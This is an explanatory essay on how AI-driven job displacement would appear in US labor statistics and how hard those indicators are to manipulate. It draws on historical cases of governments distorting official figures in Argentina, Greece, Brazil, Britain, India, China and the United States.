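# Economic Indicators of AI Job Displacement and Their Resistance to Political Manipulation

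## How AI job losses would reach the economic data

Economic indicators are statistics that governments and companies regularly publish about an economy, such as the unemployment rate, the number of jobs, and the share of national income that goes to workers. If artificial intelligence began to replace workers on a large scale, most people outside the affected firms would learn of it from these numbers. Public agencies produce the best-known indicators, and politicians appoint the agencies' heads and set their budgets. A useful indicator of AI job losses therefore has to change early enough for someone to respond and be hard to falsify, delay or degrade.

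AI job displacement is the loss of jobs, hours or hiring because AI does work that people used to do. An automation shock is displacement so fast and large that other employers cannot absorb the workers at the usual pace.

Economists disagree about whether such a shock is coming. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI specialists and experienced forecasters what would happen if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The economists' median forecast was that the participation rate, the share of adults who work or look for work, would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed about half of that fall, or some 10 million jobs, to AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's shorter account of the study, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the economists gave this scenario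 a 14% chance, and their 80% range for participation in 2050 ran from 45.5% to 61%. Most of the disagreement was about how very capable AI would affect the economy rather than how fast AI would improve. Better knowledge of AI systems would therefore not settle the question, but economic data might.

Warnings about AI job losses also far exceed what current data show. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026. In July 2026, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he saw no significant effect on the US labor market (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). McCrory was describing the present, so his assessment doesn't rule out Amodei's forecast. That same month, hundreds of economists called for immediate action (ABC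 News, 2026, *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact*).

### Displacement, recession and ordinary turnover

In December 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), American employers hired 5.3 million people and 5.3 million left their jobs, including 3.2 million who quit and 1.8 million who were laid off or dismissed. If AI cost another 100,000 people their jobs every month, the loss over a year would be serious, but monthly layoffs would rise by less than 6%.

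The official US count of displaced workers does not measure AI displacement specifically. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) reports 7.4 million displaced workers for 2023–2025, defined as people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because their workplace closed or moved, there was too little work, or their employer abolished their position or shift. The definition includes these job losses whatever the underlying cause, such as a restaurant's bankruptcy or a factory's relocation. It excludes workers whose hours are cut and graduates who can't find a job. The bureau runs the survey only every two years.

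Of the 3.3 million displaced workers who had held their jobs for at least three years, 66.1% were working again in January 2026, 18.3% were unemployed, and 15.7% had left the labor force. These figures give an idea of how quickly displaced workers usually find new jobs. A sharp fall in the share who find new work would be one sign of an automation shock, although there is no agreed threshold for one.

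In an ordinary recession, customers spend less, so firms produce less and need fewer people. Much of the hiring returns when spending recovers. After AI displaces workers, a firm can produce as much as before, or more, with fewer people, so it has no reason to hire them back. In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labor economist Berger (2026) expects much disruption to particular roles and industries but no lasting mass unemployment, and expects recessions to remain the main driver of the unemployment rate.

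### One employer, step by step

Imagine an insurance company with 400 claims handlers in three offices. It buys an AI system that can settle routine claims.

The insurer will probably stop advertising vacancies first. The National Labor Exchange, a database of online job postings run by an association of state workforce agencies and an employers' group, would show the change within a day or so. The federal survey of job openings (JOLTS) would capture it only if the insurer was among the roughly 16,000 workplaces sampled, and would not show which occupation had lost the openings. These details come from Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, an inventory of American data sources. It also cites an estimate that around a fifth of online job advertisements are for positions employers never intend to fill.

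Then the employer stops hiring junior staff. Over a year, 40 handlers quit or retire and are not replaced, leaving 360. Nobody has been laid off, so there is no layoff announcement and there are no claims for unemployment benefits. Payroll processors, the companies that run other firms' pay, are well placed to see the change because their records can include age and occupation. The graduates who would have taken those jobs may turn up as unemployed "new entrants" in the household survey, the monthly interviews behind the unemployment rate. If they go back to university and do not look for work, the rate does not count them.

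Next the insurer cuts the working week from 38 hours to 34. This removes about as much work as cutting 38 full-time jobs, but the job count stays the same because the payroll survey, the monthly survey of employers, counts anyone paid for even one hour in the pay period. The cut does appear in that survey's average weekly hours. Handlers who wanted a full week and now work under 35 hours can also appear in the household survey as part-time for economic reasons. That group numbered 4.8 million in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

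Layoffs come next. The insurer closes one office, dismisses its 120 handlers and puts the other 240 back on full hours, so average hours recover as the jobs are cut. The federal WARN Act requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff or closure. The notices go to state and local governments, and private firms compile them. Revelio Labs' *Mass-layoff Notices* (2026) covered April's notices by 7 May. There might have been no notice if the insurer had dismissed remote staff or freelancers instead. JOLTS also counts layoffs, and the payroll survey now shows fewer jobs.

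Some of the 120 apply for unemployment insurance, and their applications enter the weekly count of new claims. Others do not apply because they have already found work or do not know they qualify. The graduates who were not hired because of the freeze generally cannot claim, since they have not lost a recent job.

A handler who finds nothing and stops looking for four weeks is no longer counted in the labor force. The participation rate falls, and the unemployment rate may fall too, even though the handler hasn't found work. Something similar happened nationally in November 2026, though not necessarily because of AI. Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that employers shed 6,000 jobs and unemployment still fell because the labor force had shrunk.

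The insurer also sends less tax to the Treasury. Employers withhold income and payroll taxes from each paycheck, so these payments fall as soon as the wages stop, though severance pay can hide the drop for a while. The 120 workers also drop out of the quarterly wage records that the insurer files with the state.

The last indicator is the labor share, the part of output or income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. Suppose claims handling added $50 million of value a year and the 400 handlers cost $30 million, a labor share of 60%. With 240 handlers, the company spends $18 million on labor and, say, $4 million on the AI system. After subtracting the AI spending, the company's value added is $46 million, and labor's share of that is 39%. The fall would be smaller in national data, which also include thousands of firms that have not changed.

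This order is only the most likely one. Goldman Sachs economists estimate that AI could displace one in 11 workers and find that companies have tended to hold automation layoffs until downturns (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). In that case the layoffs would come together in a recession, when they are hardest to distinguish from its other effects. Some steps can also be skipped. A handler who soon finds worse-paid work stays in the labor force, so the participation rate doesn't change, but tax receipts fall. Such pay cuts are common. Bureau of Labor Statistics data show that among displaced long-tenured workers who had moved from one full-time job to another and reported their old pay, only about 49% earned as much as before in January 2026, down from 62% two years earlier.

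### Surveys, administrative records and alternative data

These numbers come from three kinds of sources. The first is surveys, which collect answers from a sample. The household survey covers about 60,000 households, and the payroll survey covers about 119,000 businesses and agencies that together account for 26% of all payroll jobs. Surveys can collect information that tax forms don't, such as whether a person wants more hours, but they depend on people responding, and the household survey's response rate has declined over the past decade. Sampling error also makes small changes hard to detect. The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats a monthly change in employment as statistically significant at about 122,000 in the payroll survey and only at about 650,000 in the household survey.

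Administrative records are a by-product of running a tax or benefit system. Employers must file them by law, and they cover nearly all employees. But they contain only the information the tax or benefit office needs. For instance, the federal files built from state wage records include a worker's industry but not their occupation, and they omit independent contractors.

Alternative data belong to private firms such as payroll processors and job sites, and can be fast and very detailed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks more than 730 occupations using records from ADP, which handles pay for one in six American workers. The sample is 25,000 firms that stayed with ADP for five years, so it excludes firms that were founded or went bankrupt during that time. The researchers say it does not represent the whole labor market.

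The table lists the main American indicators and the custodian of each, the office or company that collects the data and decides what to publish. Most of the delays for series from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) are based on its December 2026 release calendar.

| Indicator | Kind | Custodian | Frequency | Publication delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online job advertisements | Alternative | National Labor Exchange; private job sites | Daily | About a day |
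| Withheld taxes | Administrative | Treasury | Daily | Next working day |
| New unemployment insurance claims | Administrative | Department of Labor, from the states | Weekly | Under a week |
| Mass-layoff notices | Administrative | State governments | Continuous | Varies by state; notice is due 60 days before the layoff |
| Announced job cuts | Alternative | Challenger, Gray & Christmas | Monthly | About a week |
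| Unemployment and participation (household survey) | Survey | Bureau of Labor Statistics; the Census Bureau does the interviews | Monthly | About 3 weeks after the survey week |
| Jobs, hours and hourly earnings (payroll survey) | Survey | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Monthly | About 3 weeks after the survey pay period, then revisions |
| Job openings, hires and layoffs (JOLTS) | Survey | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Monthly | About 1 month |
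| Employment by age and occupation | Alternative | ADP, with Stanford | Monthly | 1–2 months |
| Labor share | Mixed | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Quarterly | About 10 weeks for the revised figure |
| County employment and wages | Administrative | Bureau of Labor Statistics, from state tax records | Quarterly | About 5 months |
| Linked worker and employer records | Administrative | Census Bureau, from state wage records | Quarterly | 4–6 months |
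| Income tax filings | Administrative | Internal Revenue Service | Yearly | A year or more for research use |
| Displaced worker survey | Survey | Bureau of Labor Statistics | Every 2 years | About 7 months after the interviews |

### Three tests for an indicator

An early warning is a signal that comes out before most of the damage has happened. A signal can come late because the change it measures happens late or because the data take time to publish. Suppose the insurer closed its office on Friday 16 October 2026. The layoff notice would have been due in mid-August, and new benefit claims would show up by the end of October. The October payroll survey would still count the staff, because they had drawn pay in the period that included 12 October. The closure would first appear in the payroll figures published on 4 December, seven weeks after the event. The near-complete county figures would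 follow around June 2027, and the next displaced worker survey in the second half of 2028. This timeline leaves out the year in which the company was quietly not replacing people who left. Benefit claims are published within days, but they are not an early warning because they start only once the layoffs do.

An AI exposure score measures how much of an occupation's work AI could do or already does. It can help in choosing which occupations to watch, but it cannot show that anyone has lost work. Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Iceberg Index* that standard statistics record disruption only after it happens. They calculate that AI can technically perform skills worth 11.7% of American wages, but state that their index does not predict job losses or their timing.

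An indicator must also separate AI from other causes of job loss, and nearly all the familiar ones do this badly. The unemployment rate counts a claims handler who loses her job to software the same way as one who loses it to a recession. Weekly claims can jump because of snow. Even comparing occupations that are more and less exposed to AI can mislead, because, as Brookings points out, the two groups may also differ in pandemic over-hiring, suitability for remote work, and exposure to tariffs. Employers' own explanations are unreliable too, since a chief executive would rather attribute layoffs to AI than admit to having hired too many people. The Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they use AI, but it does not link the answers to what happens to their workers.

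The remaining test is tamper-resistance, or how hard it is to falsify, suppress or degrade a number without outsiders noticing. Governments have done all three to economic statistics. Four questions help to judge the risk:

1. How many people would have to cooperate to change the number? The size of the sample is a poor guide. Some 119,000 employers feed the payroll survey, but far fewer people handle the seasonal adjustment or the model that estimates jobs at newly founded firms. What matters is the narrowest point between the raw answers and the published figure.

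2. Can outsiders recompute it? The Census Bureau releases anonymous individual answers from the household survey, so a university economist can rebuild the unemployment rate from them. Few people outside ADP can do that with ADP's records, and sellers of job-posting data usually keep their methods private.

3. Would a false figure contradict other records? Once a year the bureau corrects its job counts to match near-complete unemployment insurance tax records, a step known as the benchmark revision. Anyone who inflated the monthly counts would have to corrupt those records too or face a large correction. But the tax records take months to arrive, and a false number could do its work in the meantime.

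4. Can someone stop the series, or starve it of money? During the government shutdown of autumn 2025 nobody collected the October household survey. The official tables still have a dash where that month's unemployment rate should be, and analysts had to fall back on private data. Private series are no safer in this respect, since a company can drop one whenever it stops being worth the cost.

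## How governments have manipulated official statistics

Governments have tampered with figures for unemployment, inflation, public debt and population. The best-documented cases concern inflation and debt, because courts and auditors later examined them, but the same methods would work on job statistics. *Many shades of wrong* (Aragão and Linsi, 2022) reconstructs what happened in Argentina, Greece and Brazil from several hundred documents and almost a dozen interviews with insiders. It defines manipulation as an attempt to gain a political advantage by shaping a statistic against the judgment of a nonpartisan statistical agency, which can include attempts that break no rules.

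Governments can manipulate official statistics because many indicators have no single correct value. International manuals let statisticians choose between methods, and the choice can greatly change the result. When two researchers used several accepted methods to value foreign investors' stakes in unlisted Danish companies, their estimates ranged from 22% to 156% of Denmark's GDP.

### Five methods

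The bluntest method is falsification, in which statisticians know roughly what the right number is but the government makes them publish a different one. In the 1970s the leader of the Central African Republic reportedly had a million people added to a census that had counted about two million, according to *The manipulation of official statistics as corruption and ways of understanding it*. Falsification requires a strong government and a very weak statistical office, and it causes a scandal if it becomes public.

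In countries where nobody knows the right number, officials can ask statisticians for a convenient guess, and the statisticians who supply it may not feel that they are lying.

A government can press a more capable statistical office to use whichever accepted method gives the most favourable result. Each choice is then defensible, even though the reason for it is political.

A government can also leave the statisticians alone and change the thing they measure. Aragão and Linsi call this managing an indicator through indirect means. Before joining the euro, France took over the pension liabilities of France Télécom in return for 37.5 billion francs. It booked the payment as income and deferred the cost, which helped bring its deficit just under the 3% limit. A labor minister could similarly lower measured unemployment by moving unemployed people onto short training courses before the survey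 week.

The fifth method, which is not one of Aragão and Linsi's four types, is to withhold a number or end a series. Without falsifying any figures, a government can stop or underfund a survey, or delay a release. It can also publish a report where few people will find it, as US officials did in 2005 with findings on police traffic stops.

### Argentina, 2006–2015

Argentina's government tried three of these methods in turn. It had reason to want lower inflation figures because a presidential election was due in 2007 and, by that year, 39% of the public debt was tied to the consumer price index for Greater Buenos Aires. The national statistics institute, INDEC, compiled the index.

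In May 2006 Guillermo Moreno, Argentina's secretary of domestic trade, met technicians from INDEC, the national statistics agency. He pressed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the price index, to tell him which products her staff priced and the addresses of the shops they visited, details that the law protects. Aragão and Linsi presume that he wanted to make the shopkeepers hold down those prices, which would have made the index misleading even if INDEC calculated it correctly. Bevacqua's team refused. Moreno then made requests and threats daily, and he called her "unpatriotic", according to Quartz (2025), which interviewed her.

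Moreno made no progress for months, partly because of how INDEC worked. Staff cross-checked every entry on a secure system, and the index combined so many prices that changing a few would not reliably produce a chosen total. He also demanded changes to the method, which the staff refused too. In January 2007 the prices of lettuce and prepaid phone cards moved unexpectedly, which raised a real question about how the index should treat them. The government took the opportunity to replace Bevacqua with a loyalist, Beatriz Paglieri.

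Paglieri's team started with arguably defensible changes. They switched to a type of health insurance whose price had risen less, took hotel prices from the government's tourism office, and left out foods with "abnormal" price movements. When these changes did not lower the inflation figure enough, the team began discarding every price that had risen by more than 15% and substituting others, mainly prices that the government had agreed with trade associations. No accepted method allows this, and Aragão and Linsi consider it close to outright falsification.

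Argentina's price index for Buenos Aires moved closely with the separate indexes for Rosario and Santa Fe until 2007, when it began to fall behind them. Official inflation stayed below 9.7% that year, while surveys found that people expected inflation to reach 30% by the end of the year. The government replied that its critics' samples were small and unrepresentative.

For *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013), Cavallo used software to record the prices on the website of Argentina's largest supermarket chain every day from October 2007 to March 2011. He turned them into an index much as a statistical office would. For each category, he took the geometric mean of the daily price changes. If one brand of milk goes up 10% and another stays the same, milk has gone up by √1.10 − 1, or 4.9%. He then chained the daily changes together and averaged the categories using the official weights.

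"Online and Official Price Indexes: Measuring Argentina's Inflation", by Alberto Cavallo, compares online prices with Argentina's official price index. It makes nearly the same comparison in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela to check whether online prices are a fair test of official figures. In Chile, online prices rose 3.00% a year and official prices 3.19%. In Venezuela, the figures were 27.43% and 29.38%. The two measures also matched well in Brazil and Colombia over the whole period. In Argentina, however, online prices rose 20.14% a year and official prices 8.38%.

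Supermarket goods made up only about half of the Argentine index, and a single chain might not be representative. Cavallo therefore repeated the comparison with a second supermarket, with goods under price controls, and with 45 basic foods matched to the basket that INDEC uses to measure extreme poverty. In each case, online prices rose much faster than the official figures. When farmers blocked the roads in March 2008 and food ran short, the online price of the basic basket spiked while the official price barely changed.

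Argentina's official inflation rate rose and fell at the same times as the rate calculated from online prices, but was much lower. An index built from one-third of each day's online inflation closely resembles the official one. Cavallo suspects that someone reduced the totals at the end of the process, where only a handful of people see them. If so, INDEC's many price collectors gave no protection against manipulation. But he also calls the mechanism an open question, and accounts of Paglieri's first months describe changes to individual prices.

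The false index also distorted other statistics. Recalculated with online prices, extreme poverty in early 2011 comes to 6.69% of the population, compared with the official 2.5%. Economic growth comes to 0.5%, compared with the official figure of about 10%. Any real wage figure calculated with the index would have been distorted in the same way.

The government then targeted people who published other figures. In February 2011, it sent several economists letters that imposed large fines and threatened them with jail. Bevacqua, by then a consultant, faced fines of more than $120,000. Most of the economists stopped publishing, and seven provinces announced that they would stop releasing their own estimates. But *The Billion Prices Project* (Cavallo and Rigobon, 2016) describes an online index that had appeared every day since March 2008 and whose prices could be collected from outside the country.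 El Cronista reported that appeal courts later annulled the fines on Bevacqua and other consultants.

The IMF did not find Argentina in breach of its duty to provide accurate price and GDP data until July 2011, four and a half years after Bevacqua's removal (IMF, 2016). In February 2013 it issued a formal censure, its first against any country, which stayed in force until November 2016. The manipulation ended in December 2015, when a new government took office.

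In 2024 a court gave Moreno a three-year suspended prison sentence and barred him from public office for six years. La Voz reported that a higher court upheld his conviction and Paglieri's. The judges found that Moreno had abused his authority by pressuring INDEC between Easter 2006 and January 2007. The conviction also covers the destruction of public records, but the judges refused to add a charge of making false statements in public documents. No criminal court has ruled on the inflation figures themselves, although economists' comparisons and the IMF provide very strong evidence that they were false for almost nine years.

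By the end of 2013 the government had repaid much of the index-linked debt at a favorable price. Cavallo doubts that this was the main motive for manipulating the statistics, since the savings were small compared with the damage. He thinks it more likely that officials wanted to hide a rise in prices they believed was temporary, and then found it harder each year to admit what they had done.

### Greece: guesswork and one false figure

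Aragão and Linsi think guesswork explains more of Greece's misreported deficits than the usual account of its debt crisis, in which the government knew the true deficit and hid it. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, audited Greece in 2004 at the invitation of a new government and raised the reported deficit for every year from 1997 to 2003. It raised the 2003 figure from 1.7% of GDP to 4.6%. Greece had failed to record large military purchases and had reported surpluses in its social security funds without reliable surveys to support them.

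The same problems remained five years later. In December 2008 the Greek government forecast a deficit of 2% for 2009. By mid-2009 the forecast was 6%. A new government announced 12.7% that October, and by late 2010 the figure was 15.4%. But the original 2% was only a forecast, and the recession then sharply reduced tax revenue, which by some estimates accounts for half of the increase. Greek officials probably knew that their forecasts were too low, though not by how much. Eurostat has also repeatedly revised its own estimates for the same years.

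At least one figure was plainly false. In April 2009 the finance ministry's debt office correctly reported certain interest payments as €495 million. Its superiors changed the number to €45 million before sending it to the statistical office, lowering the reported 2008 deficit by about 0.2% of GDP. *The manipulation of official statistics as corruption and ways of understanding it* quotes Eurostat's finding. Independence would not have protected the statistical office, because it would still have received the false number.

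Andreas Georgiou, a former IMF economist, took charge of Greece's new statistical authority in August 2010. His office produced the 15.4% deficit figure, and Eurostat accepted it. Greek prosecutors accused him of inflating the deficit, which his accusers said had led to harsher austerity. The courts dismissed that accusation several times before the case closed in 2019. In 2017 an appeals court gave him a two-year suspended sentence on a separate charge of breach of duty, because he had not put the figures to a vote of the authority's board. The supreme court upheld the sentence in 2018. The European code of practice for statistics leaves such decisions to the head of the office. The prosecution did not change the published deficit, but it showed his successors that they could be prosecuted after publishing an unwelcome figure.

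### Brazil: paying late

Brazil's statistical office and central bank were harder to pressure. Dilma Rousseff's government wanted to spend more in a slowing economy and still show healthy public finances before the 2014 election.

Brazil's government first tried to change how the IMF measured its debt. Public debt in 2012 was 68% of GDP under the IMF's definition but 58.7% under the central bank's, which left out certain bonds used in monetary policy. The lower figure was below 60%, a level that a well-known economics paper had presented as risky for developing countries. The finance minister wrote to the head of the IMF asking for the change. Aragão and Linsi consider his argument valid, and the central bank had published its own version since 2008. The IMF acknowledged the point in an appendix but kept its headline figure.

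Delaying payments worked better for a while. Brazil's state-owned banks paid out unemployment benefits, family allowances and subsidies, and the treasury was supposed to reimburse them promptly. Between 2012 and 2014 it let the unpaid bills pile up. The deficit figures counted spending only when the treasury paid, and the official debt excluded what it owed the banks, so the money reached families and firms without appearing in either headline number. Nobody falsified anything, and more detailed accounts showed the late payments all along.

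Brazil's government delayed payments, which at the peak hid less than 0.8% of GDP. The federal audit court rejected the government's 2014 accounts, which helped lead to President Dilma Rousseff's impeachment and her removal in August 2016. Lawyers disagreed about whether the delays were illegal, since earlier governments had also paid late, though for shorter periods.

### Britain: changing who counts as unemployed

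Britain's monthly unemployment figure in the 1980s was a count of people at government offices, so new benefit rules could change it. Until autumn 1982, officials counted people who had registered as looking for work. They then switched to counting people who claimed benefits, which lowered the total by roughly 190,000. In 1983 the government stopped requiring many men over 60 to sign on, which removed well over 100,000 more people from the count. In 1988 most 16- and 17-year-olds lost their entitlement to benefits, so the count no longer included them.

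The Unemployment Unit, a British campaigning research group, listed about 30 changes to the official unemployment count since 1979, nearly all of which reduced it. That pattern is hard to attribute to chance, but each change was public, and many had another purpose, such as saving money or simplifying the benefit system. The government also recalculated earlier figures so that people could still follow the trend. Nobody has shown that officials falsified the count.

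Britain also had a household survey that used the international definition of unemployment, which counts people who have no job and are looking for one, whether or not they receive benefits. In 1998 the statistical office made a monthly version of that survey its main measure. The old numbers were not false, but they depended on benefit rules set by ministers, and the new headline rate did not.

### Withholding or ending a series

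India's government held back a jobs survey just before an election. The National Statistical Commission, an advisory body, approved the results of the 2017–18 labor force survey in December 2018, but the government did not publish them. Two commission members resigned in January 2019, partly in protest. Days later the newspaper *Business Standard* published leaked results showing unemployment at 6.1%, the highest in 45 years. Officials said the report was only a draft. The version they released on 31 May, after the governing party had won the election, showed the same unemployment rate.

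The government's one reasonable argument was that the survey's new design made comparisons with earlier decades risky, but that was a reason to publish it with a warning. Later in 2019, after another leak suggested that spending had fallen, the government scrapped a survey of household spending, citing poor data quality.

In August 2023, China's statistics bureau announced that it would stop publishing the unemployment rate for city residents aged 16 to 24, which had reached a record 21.3% in June. It said that the method needed work and that it was unclear whether students looking for jobs should count. The bureau resumed publication in January 2024 with students excluded, reporting a rate of 14.9% for December. Outsiders could not tell how much of the drop reflected lower unemployment, because the old series ended in June and the new one began in December.

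Leaving out students has some logic, since someone looking for a part-time job during a degree is in a different position from a graduate with no income. But the international definition includes students who are available and looking for work, and the bureau began excluding them only after a run of record highs. The new rate was low at first but had reached 18.8% by August 2024.

Argentina has had another dispute over its price index in 2026, this time about a delay. A new index had been ready for more than a year, and INDEC had announced that it would appear on 10 February. On 2 February INDEC's director, Marco Lavagna, resigned, and the economy minister, Luis Caputo, postponed the index "until the disinflation process is consolidated", without giving a new date (MercoPress, 2026).

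The old index uses a survey of what households bought in 2004 and 2005. It includes fax machines and video rentals but no streaming services, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Government denies interference after INDEC chief’s departure* (2026). The government was raising utility prices, and the new index would give utilities a weight of 14.5% instead of 9.4%. Caputo denied any interference and said the new method made almost no difference. He also argued that if inflation fell, people might credit the new method instead of the economy, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Argentina’s INDEC head steps down amid controversy over new inflation index* (2026).

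The American Statistical Association did not accept this, and its *LinkedIn post on Argentina CPI situation* (2026) called the delay government interference. Perfil's *La inflación de octubre fue del 2,2%* (2026) reports a later estimate by the consulting firm Equilibra that inflation from January to October would have been 28.1% under the new weights, compared with the official 26.3%. An economist quoted in the same article said that the old index does not systematically understate inflation, because in some months the new weights would give a lower figure.

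The dispute is much less serious than the earlier one. The gap is 1.8 percentage points over ten months, whereas online and official inflation once differed by almost 12 points a year. Nobody has accused INDEC of inventing prices, and private economists can publish their own calculations. Still, a minister overruled INDEC on when to introduce its own method, and he said openly that the timing depended on inflation.

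### Evidence from many countries

Scandals involve only the governments that were caught, so they cannot show how common manipulation is. Some researchers have therefore looked for signs of manipulation in large sets of published numbers.

Luis Martínez, an economist at the University of Chicago, compared reported GDP with the light that satellites see at night, which generally increases as an economy grows and is hard for governments to fake. His study, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), covers 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 and tests whether the same increase in light comes with higher reported GDP growth in autocracies than in democracies. If it does, either the autocracies are exaggerating or something else differs between the two groups. Martínez concludes that the most authoritarian governments overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so they would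 report true growth of 3% as roughly 4%.

The gap could have causes other than manipulation. An extra dollar of output from an oil field or a factory may produce less new light than an extra dollar from shops and housing, and autocracies may have a different mix of these. The older satellites also could not detect further brightening in city centers that were already very bright. Martínez adjusts for many differences between countries, including the makeup of their economies, and still finds the gap. He also finds stronger signs of exaggeration when growth is low, which manipulation would explain better than a fault in the satellites would. But his adjustments cannot cover every difference between countries, and an average across many countries cannot prove that a particular government lied in a particular year.

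Research on China shows how uncertain these methods are. Aragão and Linsi describe studies based on electricity use that suggest provinces overstate their growth. Another study used night lights and found that national growth may be higher than the official figures. Both findings could be true, since the central statistical office often corrects the provinces' numbers downward.

Other studies find that EU governments' first figures for public debt tend to be too low, and that autocracies leave more data unreported. Most of the biases are modest, but they tend to be larger when a government has to meet a fixed target, faces an election or is short of money. A wave of AI job losses could easily bring on an election and a shortage of money at the same time.

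### How long it lasted and what exposed it

| Case | Main method | How long it lasted | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, inflation | Biased methods, then falsification | Almost 9 years | Provincial indexes, private estimates and online prices |
| Greece, deficit | Guesswork; one altered figure | At least 1997–2009, with an audit in 2004 | Eurostat audits after changes of government |
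| Brazil, deficit and debt | Late payments | About 3 years at large scale | Detailed accounts and the federal audit court |
| Britain, unemployment | Changes to benefit rules and to the count | From 1982 until a survey became the main measure in 1998 | The changes were public; critics kept a list |
| India, jobs survey | Withholding | About 6 months | Resignations and a leak |
| China, youth unemployment | Suspension, then a new definition | 5 months without data; the definition remains | The bureau announced both |

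In these cases, governments changed methods or timing more often than they invented numbers. Such changes are easier for a government to defend because it can give a reason for them, sometimes a good one. Proven falsification is rare here, though governments would also try hardest to hide it.

Exposure was often quick, but it seldom ended the manipulation. Argentines had good reason to doubt their inflation figures within months of the manipulation starting, but the government kept publishing them for eight more years, until an election replaced it. New governments also invited both Greek audits, since they had an incentive to reveal what their predecessors had done.

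Briefly delaying an early warning indicator can do as much harm as falsifying it for a long time. India's jobs figure was accurate and was eventually published in full, but when people voted they had only a leaked version that the government disowned. A government facing rapid AI job losses might achieve everything it wanted by withholding two or three monthly reports.

Employment is also harder for outsiders to check than inflation. Argentine supermarkets posted their prices online, but companies do not publish daily counts of their claims handlers, so people who doubt an official jobs figure need records from employers, payroll companies or other public offices.

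## Political pressure on the US Bureau of Labor Statistics

The Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles the main US job figures and the consumer price index. It is part of the Department of Labor but operates independently, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*. The president nominates its commissioner, and the Senate confirms the nominee for a four-year term. On 1 August 2025, President Donald Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, hours after a weak jobs report, and said the numbers were rigged. Nobody has produced evidence that they were. But the bureau has lost a fifth of its staff since 2024, and one month of its household survey is permanently missing.

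### From the survey to the release

Economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics turn answers from the payroll and household surveys into the national estimates in the jobs report. A radio report on WRVO (2012) described the secrecy around this work. Only people with business in the economists' offices could enter, the IT department had to stay away, and the cleaners did not collect the trash in the days before a release.

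The bureau's economists finish a draft of the jobs report by early Wednesday, two days before publication, and several groups of colleagues review it. Mayerowitz (2012) reported that the commissioner usually doesn't get involved before Wednesday. William Beach, whom Trump nominated as commissioner in his first term, has said that staff have locked the numbers into the computer system by then. On Thursday afternoon the bureau sends the report to the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, whose chair gives the president a copy. The labor secretary sees it at about 8:00 on Friday morning, and the public at 8:30. About a week later, the bureau releases the anonymous individual survey answers, which outsiders can use to recompute the unemployment rate.

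The Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive Number 3* (1985) sets the rules on timing and comment. Agencies must publish each year's release dates before the year begins and can move one only in special, unforeseen circumstances. They must announce a change of method at least three monthly reports before it takes effect. People with early access, other than the president, can have the figures no more than 30 minutes before release. Officials outside the agency may not comment publicly until an hour after the release.

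An official at the Office of Management and Budget, which is part of the president's own executive office, can grant exceptions to the rules on dates, notice, early access and comment. The directive sets no penalty for breaking these rules. Trump tweeted at 7:21 on the morning of a 2018 jobs report that he was looking forward to the numbers. Goodman, in *Locked-Up Journalists. Espionage*, describes how the tweet broke the embargo and moved the bond market.

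### What a false number would take

A president who wanted to overstate July's job growth by 100,000 would not see the figure until Thursday afternoon, after the staff had finished and reviewed it. Someone would then have to reopen the estimates and spread 100,000 nonexistent jobs across industries so that the parts still added up to the total. The economists who had reviewed the draft on Wednesday would see that the number published on Friday was different.

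If the staff added 100,000 imaginary jobs to the July total and then reported the August total accurately, August's job growth would look 100,000 lower than it was, because growth is the difference between one month's total and the next. To hide this, they would have to keep the imaginary jobs in every later total. To raise reported growth by 100,000 every month for a year, they would have to overstate total employment by 1.2 million by the end, and the yearly benchmark revision against tax records would show a gap of that size.

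The annual benchmark revision might not expose a smaller falsification. Adding 50,000 jobs a month would inflate the count by 600,000 over a year, less than the bureau's preliminary benchmark revisions of 818,000 in 2024 and 911,000 in 2025, which involved no falsification. The main protection against a fraud of that size is that the staff would refuse to take part or would tell someone.

Other kinds of interference don't require anyone to lie. A president can fire the commissioner, freeze hiring and ask Congress for a smaller budget. A commissioner who is short of money can shrink a sample or end a series. The bureau can change a method after giving three months' notice, and the Office of Management and Budget can approve a later release date. Each of these steps needs the agreement of a few people, most of whom the president appoints.

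### Nixon in 1971 and the claims of 2012

Richard Nixon's administration drew wide criticism in 1971 for how it publicly described some of the bureau's unemployment data. Nixon also believed that Jewish officials at the bureau were working against him. He had an aide, Fred Malek, count how many of its senior staff were Jewish, and soon afterward two senior officials lost their positions in a reorganization. The administration put pressure on the people who explained the figures, but there is no sign that anyone altered the figures. Congress responded by holding monthly hearings on the unemployment rate, and the first version of the rules for releasing statistics followed, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Statistical Policy Directive 4*.

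The accusation in 2012 came from the opposition. A month before Barack Obama stood for re-election, the bureau reported that unemployment had fallen from 8.1% to 7.8%. Paul Broun, a Republican congressman, said the report raised questions. Mayerowitz reported that Conn Carroll, an editorial writer at the *Washington Examiner*, did not think the bureau had "cooked" the numbers but suggested that Democrats had lied to the interviewers about finding work. Tony Fratto, who had worked in George W. Bush's White House, told fellow Republicans to drop the conspiracy theories.

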